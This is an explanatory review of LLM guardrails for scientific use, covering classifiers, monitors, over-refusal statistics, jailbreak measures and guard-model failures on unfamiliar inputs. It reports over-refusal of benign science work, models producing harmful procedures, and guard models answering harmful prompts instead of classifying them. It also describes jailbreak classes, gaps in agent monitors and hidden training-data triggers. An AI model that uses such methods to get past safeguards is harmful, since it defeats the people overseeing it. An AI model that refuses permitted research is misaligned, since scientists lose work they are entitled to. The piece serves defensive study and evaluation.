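# Robustness of LLM Guardrails to Jailbreaks and Unfamiliar Inputs in Scientific Applications

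## What guardrails do and the two ways they fail

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text. A guardrail is any check, inside or around the model, that blocks, reroutes or limits requests, answers or actions. Developers add guardrails because a model that can explain how a vaccine works has usually also learned things that could help someone do serious harm, and a typed question can't prove who wrote it.

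Guardrails fail in two related ways. Some people disguise harmful requests to get help that a model's safeguards should block, which is called jailbreaking. Others, with no bad intent, send material that differs in form or subject from the data the system learned from. A guardrail may wrongly block this out-of-distribution (OOD) input or wrongly let it through. Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, listed resistance to attack and the handling of OOD inputs as separate duties of a guardrail. They reproduced a comparison of six guardrail toolkits of the time, which credited none with robustness and only one with handling OOD inputs.

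### The path of a request

Suppose a biochemist uploads a paper on heat-stable enzymes to an assistant, asks for a summary, and then asks the assistant to write and run a short script that redraws one of the graphs.

The input check runs before the model writes anything, and it usually covers more than the biochemist's message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) run on every request and also review files, search results, stored memory and content from connected services. A passage deep in the uploaded paper can therefore trigger a block even if the biochemist typed nothing unusual. An input check can allow a request, refuse it or reroute it. Anthropic reroutes most flagged requests, but not attempts to extract the model's reasoning. A flagged biology request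 goes to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers in the same conversation with a notice that the model has changed.

A request that passes reaches the model, whose training to decline certain requests is itself a guardrail. The model works from the whole conversation and can refuse or give an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. Developers can also monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes classifiers that do this in higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it, then either resumes the text or stops it permanently.

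An output check examines the answer, which is often easier to judge than the question because a request can hide its purpose, while a harmful answer generally has to contain the harmful information. OpenAI scans every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier flags text related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then compares the flagged text with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. Such checks can act after an answer has begun, so a user may see it stop partway.

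Tool permissions limit what a model may do when it acts as an agent, running code, browsing or operating software for the user. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a sealed-off workspace and can block them. A confirmation policy requires the agent to get the user's approval before some consequential steps, such as purchases. Another monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that people using ChatGPT or Codex may get to review a paused action before the work continues, whereas a task running through the company's programming interface stops. This monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold up each step for inspection, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

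Account monitoring covers a longer period. A user can spread a harmful project over many sessions in steps that each look acceptable, and a check of one exchange at a time is unlikely to catch it. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company can then apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for verified access (looser safeguards for people whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked), or suspend the account. In a separate description of its biology safeguards, OpenAI says it may also notify law enforcement in egregious cases.

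One layer can hide the failure of another. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several configurations of a later OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early variant with the system-level biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them. Testing only the complete product would have missed the weakness in the model. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the benchmark.

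### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many of these checks rely on a guard model, a separate model trained to label requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. A guard model typically produces a score, here from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the content looks more harmful. The guardrail acts when the score is above a set threshold. A false positive is a harmless request that the guardrail blocks or reroutes, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through.

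The table gives invented scores for ten requests to a biology assistant, six harmless and four harmful, and the result at two thresholds.

| Request | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explain photosynthesis | Harmless | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed |
| B. Summarise a paper on soil bacteria | Harmless | 0.08 | Allowed | Allowed |
| C. Harmful request in an unfamiliar form | Harmful | 0.22 | **Missed** | **Missed** |
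| D. Interpret a routine blood test | Harmless | 0.31 | Allowed | Allowed |
| E. Plan cold storage for vaccines | Harmless | 0.44 | Allowed | Allowed |
| F. Harmful request posing as coursework | Harmful | 0.58 | Blocked | **Missed** |
| G. Specialist's question, dense with abbreviations | Harmless | 0.63 | **False alarm** | Allowed |
| H. Safety officer's question about laboratory waste | Harmless | 0.74 | **False alarm** | Allowed |
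| I. Thinly disguised harmful request | Harmful | 0.86 | Blocked | Blocked |
| J. Openly harmful request | Harmful | 0.97 | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of 0.50, the guardrail misses one of the four harmful requests and blocks two of the six harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.80 allows the specialist's and the safety officer's requests, but also lets harmful request F through. The guardrail misses request C at both settings. A threshold of 0.20 would catch it, but would also block D, E, G and H, two thirds of the harmless requests. Changing the threshold doesn't change the guard model's scores, and developers have to improve those scores to reduce both kinds of error at once.

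Anthropic has tried both remedies. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting many false positives because it judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier still blocks. Anthropic later narrowed this margin by rewriting the rules behind the training data and retraining the classifier to better separate benign questions from dual-use ones, whose answers could serve both research and harm.

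Deployed systems show a similar trade-off. OpenAI reports that on SecureBio's BioTIER test, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests meant for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Misses fell from about 34% to 17%, and false positives rose from 1% to nearly 5%. The two systems differ in far more than a threshold. A miss on this test is an answer that the graders did not count as a refusal, so it is not necessarily dangerous.

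Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in real traffic than in the table, so blocking even five per cent of harmless requests could mean that nearly all blocked requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and Astra's BioTIER rates held, then among 100,000 requests the safeguards would block about 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,700 harmless ones.

### Counting successful attacks

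Researchers who study jailbreaks use a related set of measures. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and comparison of jailbreak guardrails, write P for the attacker's prompt, R for the model's response and G for the harmful goal. For a guardrail that inspects prompts, a jailbreak succeeds only when two conditions hold together:

Assess(guardrail, P) = allow, and Judge(R, G) = true.

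The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the guardrail passes the prompt and the model then produces something that a judge, usually another program, finds to meet the harmful goal. The survey also tracks a pass-guardrail rate, which counts only whether the guardrail let the attempt through. If the four harmful requests in the table are treated as attacks, the pass-guardrail rate is 25% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher. If the model then declined request F, the attack success rate at the higher threshold would be 25%.

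An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%, over 15 attempts and about 64% over 50. For this reason, OpenAI reports one of its jailbreak tests by attacker budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

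It also matters how many harmful questions a jailbreak works on. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a subject area, so whoever has it doesn't need to start again with each question. In a draft scheme for grading the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, Anthropic points out that when causing harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

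### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Honest users can send a system inputs unlike its training data without realizing it. For example, a battery laboratory's assistant might have a guard model trained on questions about battery chemistry written in ordinary English sentences. A technician who wants to know why a cell is losing capacity might paste in the raw export from the test machine, forty columns of figures under abbreviated headings, and add only the word "why?" She should get the usual help, because only the format of her question is new.

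Her colleague asks about an electrolyte that chemists first described after the developers finished collecting training data. The topic is new but within the system's field, so the assistant should still try to help, although both its answer and the guard model's score are based on less evidence. Someone else in the laboratory asks for a letter disputing a parking fine. The request is harmless but outside the assistant's purpose, and the laboratory may prefer a short reply that points the person elsewhere.

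None of the three inputs is dangerous, but they call for different responses. A guard model with only two labels, allowed and not allowed, cannot represent that difference. It will still score the machine export, and that score may look as definite as its score for a plain question about photosynthesis.

Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on the part of the system. The main model has usually been trained on far more varied text than the guard model has, and its own refusal training also covers a much narrower range of examples. It may therefore correctly interpret an input that is unlike anything in the data used to train its safeguards.

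### Where the two failures meet, and where they part

Many jailbreaks exploit this gap. Wang and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues with identifying two weaknesses behind jailbreaks: OOD inputs, and conflicts between a model's safety objectives and its capabilities. Several of the attack families in the survey, including rare languages and encodings, change the form of a harmful request but keep it understandable to the model. This makes the request less like the examples developers used to train the safeguards. Request C in the table is an example of such an attack.

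The specialist behind request G wrote it in the ordinary way, without altering it to evade the guard. Specialists routinely use technical shorthand, include instrument files and ask about recent findings, all of which may lie outside the guard model's training data. Simple rules therefore have serious drawbacks. A rule that treated everything unfamiliar as suspect would catch C but continue to block G. A rule that treated unfamiliar inputs as safe would help the specialist, but it would also give attackers a reliable way to get harmful requests past the guard.

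Jailbreaks and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap only partly. Some attackers break a harmful task into pieces that each look like an everyday question. Better handling of OOD inputs would do little to stop them, so checks that follow a whole conversation or account matter more. A successful jailbreak is by definition a false negative, but an honest, unfamiliar question can cause either a false negative or a false positive.

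Honest users and attackers differ more in how they respond to a refusal. An honest user may rephrase once or twice and then give up or complain, while an attacker learns from the refusal and tries again. OpenAI imitates this in its red-teaming, which tests a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. Its simulated attackers respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. One measured portion of the automated red-teaming for GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. The search still found new jailbreaks that drew out help with software exploits, and OpenAI then added countermeasures.

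So the two failures need different evidence. The error rate on a fair sample of honest users' requests is a reasonable guide to what those users will experience. But an average error rate can badly understate the risk from attackers, because people who find one gap will keep using it and may share it with others.

Measures that slow attackers' search for jailbreaks can also burden honest users. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model produces any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charges add up for an attacker who probes the system thousands of times, but a biologist can also be charged when the classifier wrongly blocks a harmless question.

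## Why scientific use is harder to protect

Scientific work makes both kinds of guardrail failure more likely, for several separate reasons. Good measurements support some of these reasons, but the evidence for others is mostly examples.

### Legitimate and harmful work can need the same knowledge

Anthropic explains the dual-use problem with two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work that isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In either case, a guardrail that blocked the dangerous-looking step would also have blocked the medicine. People who want to do harm can exploit this by presenting their work as ordinary research. In the extreme case, their request is identical to an honest scientist's, and a guard model would need other information to tell them apart, such as who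 is asking or what else the account has requested. In August 2026 Anthropic was still sending dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Often, though, the risky request differs from the safe one only in a detail. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a high-priority pathogen, or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models given the same prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the versions apart, although six models refused more often overall. The risk labels follow the target's regulatory status, so refusing the riskiest version is not always correct. For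 example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train this distinction into models that work with molecules. Their training data has separate labels for whether a molecule is hazardous and whether the request seeks a practical procedure. After training, a model called Omni-Mol produced no usable harmful procedures in their tests and wrongly refused only 1% of legitimate requests about hazardous molecules. But it also refused 11% to 16% of ordinary molecular tasks, up from none before training. In a second model, ReactXT, refusals of ordinary tasks rose from under 1% to more than a third.

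### Notation that guard models rarely see

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string. Methanol, which is poisonous, is CO (also the ordinary formula for carbon monoxide), and ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO. Nothing in the spelling shows which alcohol is poisonous, and a guard model trained mostly on conversational English has probably seen few such strings. Protein sequences, written as long runs of letters, cause the same difficulty. In code that controls an instrument, the hazard may be a single number, such as a temperature that is safe for one vessel but not for another. All of these can be out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for the guard model.

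*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards detect hazards in this kind of material. In 46 tasks, the request reads like normal laboratory work, and the danger becomes clear only when someone analyses an attached file, such as a protein sequence. Another 61 tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% for the concealed hazards and from 7% to 74% for the published research, and nearly every combination refused the published research tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to wording in both sets.

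This result is partly due to the researchers deliberately keeping obvious warning words out of the concealed tasks. The study shows that vocabulary can mislead the filters, but not how often real hazards lack suspicious vocabulary.

Changing the form of an input can also alter the model's own behaviour. Before the SafeMol training, Wang and colleagues found that Omni-Mol gave usable harmful procedures in 38% of tests with text alone and in 66% when it also received a molecular graph, a data structure that lists atoms and the bonds between them. Adding graphs reduced ReactXT's rate from 27% to zero, but its performance on harmless tasks also collapsed, so it may simply have become less able to answer.

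Ordinary testing can hide such weaknesses. Related proteins have similar sequences, so if a developer splits a collection into training and test sets at random, close relatives of the test proteins end up in the training data. In *SafeBench-Seq*, Khan (2025) grouped proteins by similarity and kept whole groups out of training. Compared with this stricter test, random splits substantially overestimated how well simple classifiers recognise hazardous proteins.

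### Judging harm takes expertise

Even specialists find it hard to say how dangerous a scientific answer is. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise rate material from 173 high-risk scientific queries. Each sample took almost 90 minutes on average. The raters agreed only moderately about overall harm (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much more on the narrower questions of whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.81) and how much the answer added to what was already public (0.77).

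Automated judges that gave a single overall score missed things an expert would notice. Their scores hardly changed when researchers altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work. A judge that worked through a checklist and looked up technical claims lowered its scores by 27%. Its scores also agreed far better with the experts' scores, but the comparison favoured it because the experts' combined score used the same two-part formula.

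A guard model has an easier task than these raters in that it only has to decide whether to block, but it has to decide quickly, usually without a checklist or a reference library. Extra reasoning may help a little. Wintermute and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards when asked to assess the request, compared with 13% when asked only to do the task. They call these estimates preliminary because the providers' filters blocked so many requests before the models could reason about them.

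### Mistakes can do harm without an attacker

An honest scientist with a harmless question can still get hurt if the answer is wrong. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) includes 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with hidden hazards, and none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying the hazards. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. This kind of failure still matters for guardrails, because a filter for malicious requests won't catch a wrong answer to a harmless question. A wrong reaction temperature looks much like a right one, so catching it requires checking whether the answer is correct.

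Wrong answers can also damage the research record. A model may invent a compound or a reference, or write a protocol that nobody can reproduce, and other scientists may build on the result before anyone notices the error.

Pantha and colleagues, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and NASA, emphasized such errors in their 2024 framework for scientific guardrails. Its four dimensions are trustworthiness, ethics and bias, safety, and legal compliance. Within these, the researchers assessed how much existing guardrails would have to change for scientific use and found the largest gaps in requirements that rarely arise in ordinary chat.

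A model's built-in knowledge stops when its training data ends, so it may present a superseded finding about vaccines as confidently as a current one. Context also matters, since farming advice that suits a temperate region can ruin crops in a dry one. When studies conflict, a scientific assistant should recognise the conflict, weigh the evidence and report the disagreement. It should also respect intellectual property by crediting sources and flagging text that may need a licence or contain a patentable idea.

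A system could meet all four demands and still be easy to jailbreak. The framework lists jailbreak prevention and OOD checks among the areas that need only minimal adaptation for science. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's table of six toolkits, which shows almost no features of either kind to adapt. The table comes from *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024). Only Guardrails AI is marked for OOD inputs; the others are Llama Guard, Nvidia NeMo, TruLens, Guidance AI and LMQL. However, the table records features but does not measure performance, and some of the tools had other purposes. Guidance AI and LMQL mainly control the form of a model's output, and TruLens helps developers evaluate their applications.

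Defences against jailbreaks have since become a common feature. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists jailbreak detection as a feature of three of six guard models, including IBM's Granite and WildGuard. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists full defences against manipulation in two of five systems and a partial defence in another. Both comparisons come from developers presenting their own product, and in each one only that product has every feature. The *OpenGuardrails* table has no column for OOD inputs. Performance on new material also remains a problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard model with the highest overall accuracy scored 91% on public test prompts but 34% on newly written ones.

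Researchers have more science-specific tests than they did in 2024. *SoSBench* (2025) has 3,000 prompts about hazards in six fields, from chemistry to psychology. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) includes tests of research ethics and of whether small wording changes in chemistry questions affect a model's performance.

### Attacks during use and attacks on training data

A scientific system can also be compromised before anyone types a request. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) presents a taxonomy of eight threat categories, organized by when the threats occur.

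| Stage | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During use | Scientific narrative manipulation | The model invents a compound or misreads genomic data |
| During use | Data confidentiality breach | Patient records or unpublished results leak |
| During use | Ethical compliance evasion | A jailbreak draws out dangerous laboratory help |
| During use | Computational resource disruption | Requests exhaust a shared supercomputer |
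| Training | Experimental data corruption | Someone adds false clinical trial data to the training set |
| Training | Embedded scientific bias | A hidden trigger makes a model favour a competitor's drug candidates |
| Training | Literature retrieval distortion | Someone plants false findings in a database the model searches |
| Training | Research pipeline manipulation | A tampered model file runs malicious code |

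A check on incoming requests offers little protection against corrupted training. A model with a hidden trigger can behave normally until the trigger appears, and the trigger may be as innocent-looking as a chemical identifier. Standard tests of ability may not reveal the problem either. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a medical study in which misinformation made up just 0.001% of the training data, yet the resulting model could produce harmful content and still pass standard medical exams.

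The boundary between the two stages is less clear than the table suggests. Documents planted in a searchable database reach the model during use and need not affect its training. Some of the taxonomy's "narrative manipulation" is ordinary error with no attacker involved.

The paper also proposes a three-layer defence. A red-teaming layer would use a team of AI agents to write attacks specific to science, and would collect the ones that work. An internal layer would use that collection to train a safer model at the core of the system. An external layer would screen requests for unusual language and risky intent, then check answers for factual support, dangerous advice and confidential data.

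This architecture is conceptual. The paper does not measure how well it works or how much computing it needs, leaving both questions to future work with prototypes. Specialist notation could make parts of it difficult to apply. For example, one suggested input check looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and a protein sequence or an instrument log might also get a low probability.

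### Guardrails built for science

*Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents SciGuard, an earlier system that was tested. SciGuard is a language-model agent that sits between the user and specialised chemistry programs, such as those that predict toxicity or plan how to make a compound, so the user cannot reach these programs directly.

SciGuard starts each request with a set of written safety principles and examples, and it can also consult the user's earlier requests. It can look up a compound in PubChem, a public chemical database, and compare its structure with those of known hazardous substances. One measure it can use is Tanimoto similarity:

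similarity = features that both molecules have ÷ features that at least one of them has.

A high score is only a clue, since similar molecules such as methanol and ethanol can differ greatly in toxicity. SciGuard then plans its steps, runs the tools it needs, and answers or refuses. For example, if a user asks whether aspirin can pass from the blood into the brain, it retrieves aspirin's structure, checks its safety, runs a prediction program and writes a reply. These steps supply some of the chemical knowledge that a general guard model lacks. Each tool call typically adds two to five seconds.

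The evaluation used a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning completely harmless. On 432 malicious queries, SciGuard running on GPT-4 scored 5.00, but GPT-4 alone scored 4.89, which left little room for improvement. On 60 jailbreak prompts the difference was larger, with SciGuard scoring 5.00 and GPT-4 alone 4.33. However, a much simpler defence that surrounds each request with reminders to behave responsibly also scored 5.00, so this test gives no evidence that the databases and chemistry tools improved resistance to jailbreaks. SciGuard's score also depended heavily on the underlying model, falling to 3.43 with the weaker Mixtral.

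Retrieval had a clearer benefit on legal questions. SciGuard answered 84% of them correctly, compared with 64% without retrieving legal documents. It also remained helpful on 115 benign queries, with an average score of 4.7, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4 alone.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the perfect safety scores. GPT-4 judged the answers, and although He and colleagues compared its scores with those of three people on 60 answers, none of those 60 came from SciGuard. The jailbreaks also started from prompts on a public website, and nobody adapted them to SciGuard, so a person who studied the system and adjusted the attack might do better. The researchers acknowledge that SciGuard's judgements still depend partly on what users tell it, which may be false.

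BioSafe-Guard, from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), is a more recent and much simpler guardrail. It is a small classifier built on a language model trained on biomedical papers. Its developers trained the classifier on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 harmless protein-design requests. It cut the study's measure of hazardous output to 0.5% or less for all 32 models tested. The classifier reads only the request, so these are not 32 independent tests of it. None of the test prompts appeared in its training data, but Khan's protein results show that this alone does not establish how it would handle unfamiliar material.

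### How much of science needs heavy filtering

Most scientific questions are far from this kind of danger. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that even within biology only a tiny fraction of knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and that guardrails should isolate that fraction and leave the rest open. Its results for 52 models give this view some support. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions, although many of those also answered most of the high-risk ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of high-risk prompts, 96.4%, but also refused nearly a quarter of the benign ones, mostly on topics close to the boundary between benign and high-risk.

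Stricter safeguards do not always interfere much with benign use. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of high-risk prompts in the first test and 73.5% in a repeat in July 2026, while its answers to benign questions hardly changed.

False positives can also be more disruptive in research than in conversation. A person can rephrase a question, but Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an automated research process that depends on every step. If each step independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, a ten-step process would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption.

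The security gained in return may be smaller than a high refusal rate suggests. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, one permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts. A user refused by a stricter model could switch to it, though the tests did not check whether its answers were accurate or useful. This objection is weaker for the most capable models. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else, so an older, more permissive model would not be a substitute. That is a reason to filter a few subjects strictly in the strongest models, but not to filter all of science that way.

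## Why guard models miss inputs unlike their training data

Strict filtering of a few subjects works only if the guard model recognises those subjects when the wording or format is new. Guard models often fail at this, largely because of how developers collect training examples and test the models.

### Learning a cue instead of the harm

Developers typically train a guard model by showing a language model thousands of prompts labelled safe or unsafe and adjusting it until its verdicts match the labels. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can match the labels using any pattern that separates the two groups. If most of the unsafe examples contain violent verbs, the model can classify those examples correctly by reacting to the verbs, and nothing in the training forces it to take account of the rest of the sentence.

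Lek and colleagues tested 12 existing guards on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard, one of the most accurate guards on ordinary benchmarks, flagged 23% of them as unsafe, and a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 72%. When the researchers showed the guards each prompt a piece at a time, the unsafe score often jumped from low to near its maximum as soon as one suspicious phrase appeared.

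Training a model to resist attacks can also make it rely on surface cues. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) gives an example of a model that rejects a harmless prompt when one attack-related word is added, although it answered normally before its defensive training. Wintermute and colleagues' results for concealed laboratory hazards suggest that relying on cues can also cause models to miss harmful inputs.

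Written instructions do not always control what a guard model flags. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on examples of cyber harm, with a prompt that asked only about cyberattacks. After training, it also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, which the prompt did not cover. When they changed the prompt to ask whether the user was French, it still flagged the cyber examples. Adding general instruction-following exercises to the training reduced both problems. Rewriting a guard's instructions may therefore change its behaviour less than a laboratory expects.

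A classifier may also use a prompt's source as a cue. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Some contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as office email, so a classifier can do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the activations of a Llama model and measured them by AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time during training and tested on it. For classifiers trained on three other language models' activations, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

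Proving that source cues cause this drop is harder. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the cues are available. Among the 50 most influential features in the Llama model, 14 lost at least half their weight when some dataset was missing. But deleting those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that they explain the gap. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried came close to closing the gap. Removing the signals that best identified the dataset, one of the seven, slightly reduced accuracy on unseen datasets. This suggests that information about a prompt's source partly overlaps with information about its harmfulness inside the model.

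### Attack styles missing from the training data

Developers also have to decide which kinds of attack to include in training. Four broad classes of jailbreak come up often:

- Reframing places a harmful request in an innocent-looking setting, such as fiction or professional work.
- Encoding rewrites the request in symbols or a code that the main model can still interpret.
- Translation moves the request into a language that is rare in the safety training data.
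- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages that each look acceptable.

Learning to spot one class of jailbreak may not help a guard spot another. For example, an encoded request looks strange, but a reframed one can read like any other well-written message.

In an early comparison, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) tested 18 defences and found that their performance varied greatly with the style of jailbreak. One was a perplexity filter, the kind of check for improbable text that Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest. Researchers had proposed it to catch attacks that add computer-generated near-gibberish. In a 2025 version of the study, which covers 15 defences, the filter caught 9% of the attacks in the main test set and 0.3% in a second set, presumably because most of the attacks were too fluent for it to flag.

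The researchers also trained their own classifiers and tested them on datasets kept out of training. The simplest, which looked only at individual words, caught 62% of attacks from familiar datasets and 40% from unfamiliar ones. The detection rate of a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, fell only from 96% to 91%. But the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged more harmless prompts from unfamiliar datasets, about 2.9% compared with 0.4% from familiar ones.

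These small classifiers did as well on the unfamiliar datasets as many larger guards that need more compute. Zizzo and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Public datasets might represent real attacks well, in which case small classifiers may be good enough, or the datasets might be too narrow to show the advantage of larger guards. The unfamiliar set contained only 376 attacks, too few to determine which explanation is right.

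Detection rates in more recent tests also depend on the type of attack. In Fomin's tests, Meta's LlamaGuard detected 97% of plainly harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2, which Meta built to detect attacks on a model's instructions, caught 37% of the harmful requests and 49% of the jailbreaks. A single average for either guard would mostly reflect the mix of attacks in the test.

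### A steep drop on new prompts

Test prompts can also leak into training, because developers often build training sets from the same public collections that researchers use to test guards. If a guard was trained on a test prompt or a close copy of it, a high score is weak evidence that it will handle new prompts well.

Richard Young looked for signs of this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025). He tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, with 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. He ran each prompt once on each guard and used a program to convert the replies into verdicts. The table gives results for six of the guards, and its last column covers the harmless prompts from both sets.

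| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Gap in points | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

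Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall but had the largest gap. Young takes the gap as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to public benchmarks, possibly because test prompts had leaked into its training data, though he acknowledges that the study cannot prove a leak.

The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. A guard that allows nearly every prompt will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it blocks the same share of each kind of prompt in both. The difference in mix accounts for about 24 points of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop. It explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, which, judging from the published totals, caught about 91% of the harmful prompts in the public set and only about 30% of those in the new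 one.

The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while Young wrote most of the new ones to sound respectable, framing 47 as research and 28 as business. Averaged over all the guards, the error rate was 77% on the research prompts and 97% on the business prompts, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard public test. But the error rate was also about 55% on two public collections of jailbreaks, so public prompts were not necessarily easy to catch. To separate novelty from difficulty, a study would need new prompts that ask openly for harm and public prompts that sound respectable. Fomin's experiment separates them better because it changes whether the classifier has seen a dataset while keeping the type of classifier the same.

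Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the new prompts asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another asks for an exception to a shop's refund policy. The borderline prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and one from a student preparing for a toxicology exam. Young's two annotators agreed closely on such labels, but a toxicologist could still disagree with both. Young counts most of the guards' decisions to allow borderline prompts as misses, though some of those decisions would be correct for a scientific assistant.

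The new set is also small, and Young puts its margin of error at about 8 points either way. That is far too little to explain a 57-point drop, but enough to make the ranking of guards with close scores uncertain.

A guard can have a small gap between the two sets because it does poorly on both. Random guessing would be right about half the time on each set and have no gap, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's scores were not far from that. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and failed to allow a third of the harmless ones. Some of its errors may not have been judgements about harm. Young reports that it explicitly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, and many of the other misses were apparently replies that the scoring program could not interpret as a verdict. Young recommends choosing guards by how well they generalise, but buyers should look at misses and false alarms on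 new prompts.

In some of those replies, the guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of cases and Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Some answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to block. Young attributes this behavior to the guards' origins as general assistants. A system that accepts only a fixed set of labels from its guard can keep such text from reaching a user, but it still needs a rule for when the guard returns no valid label.

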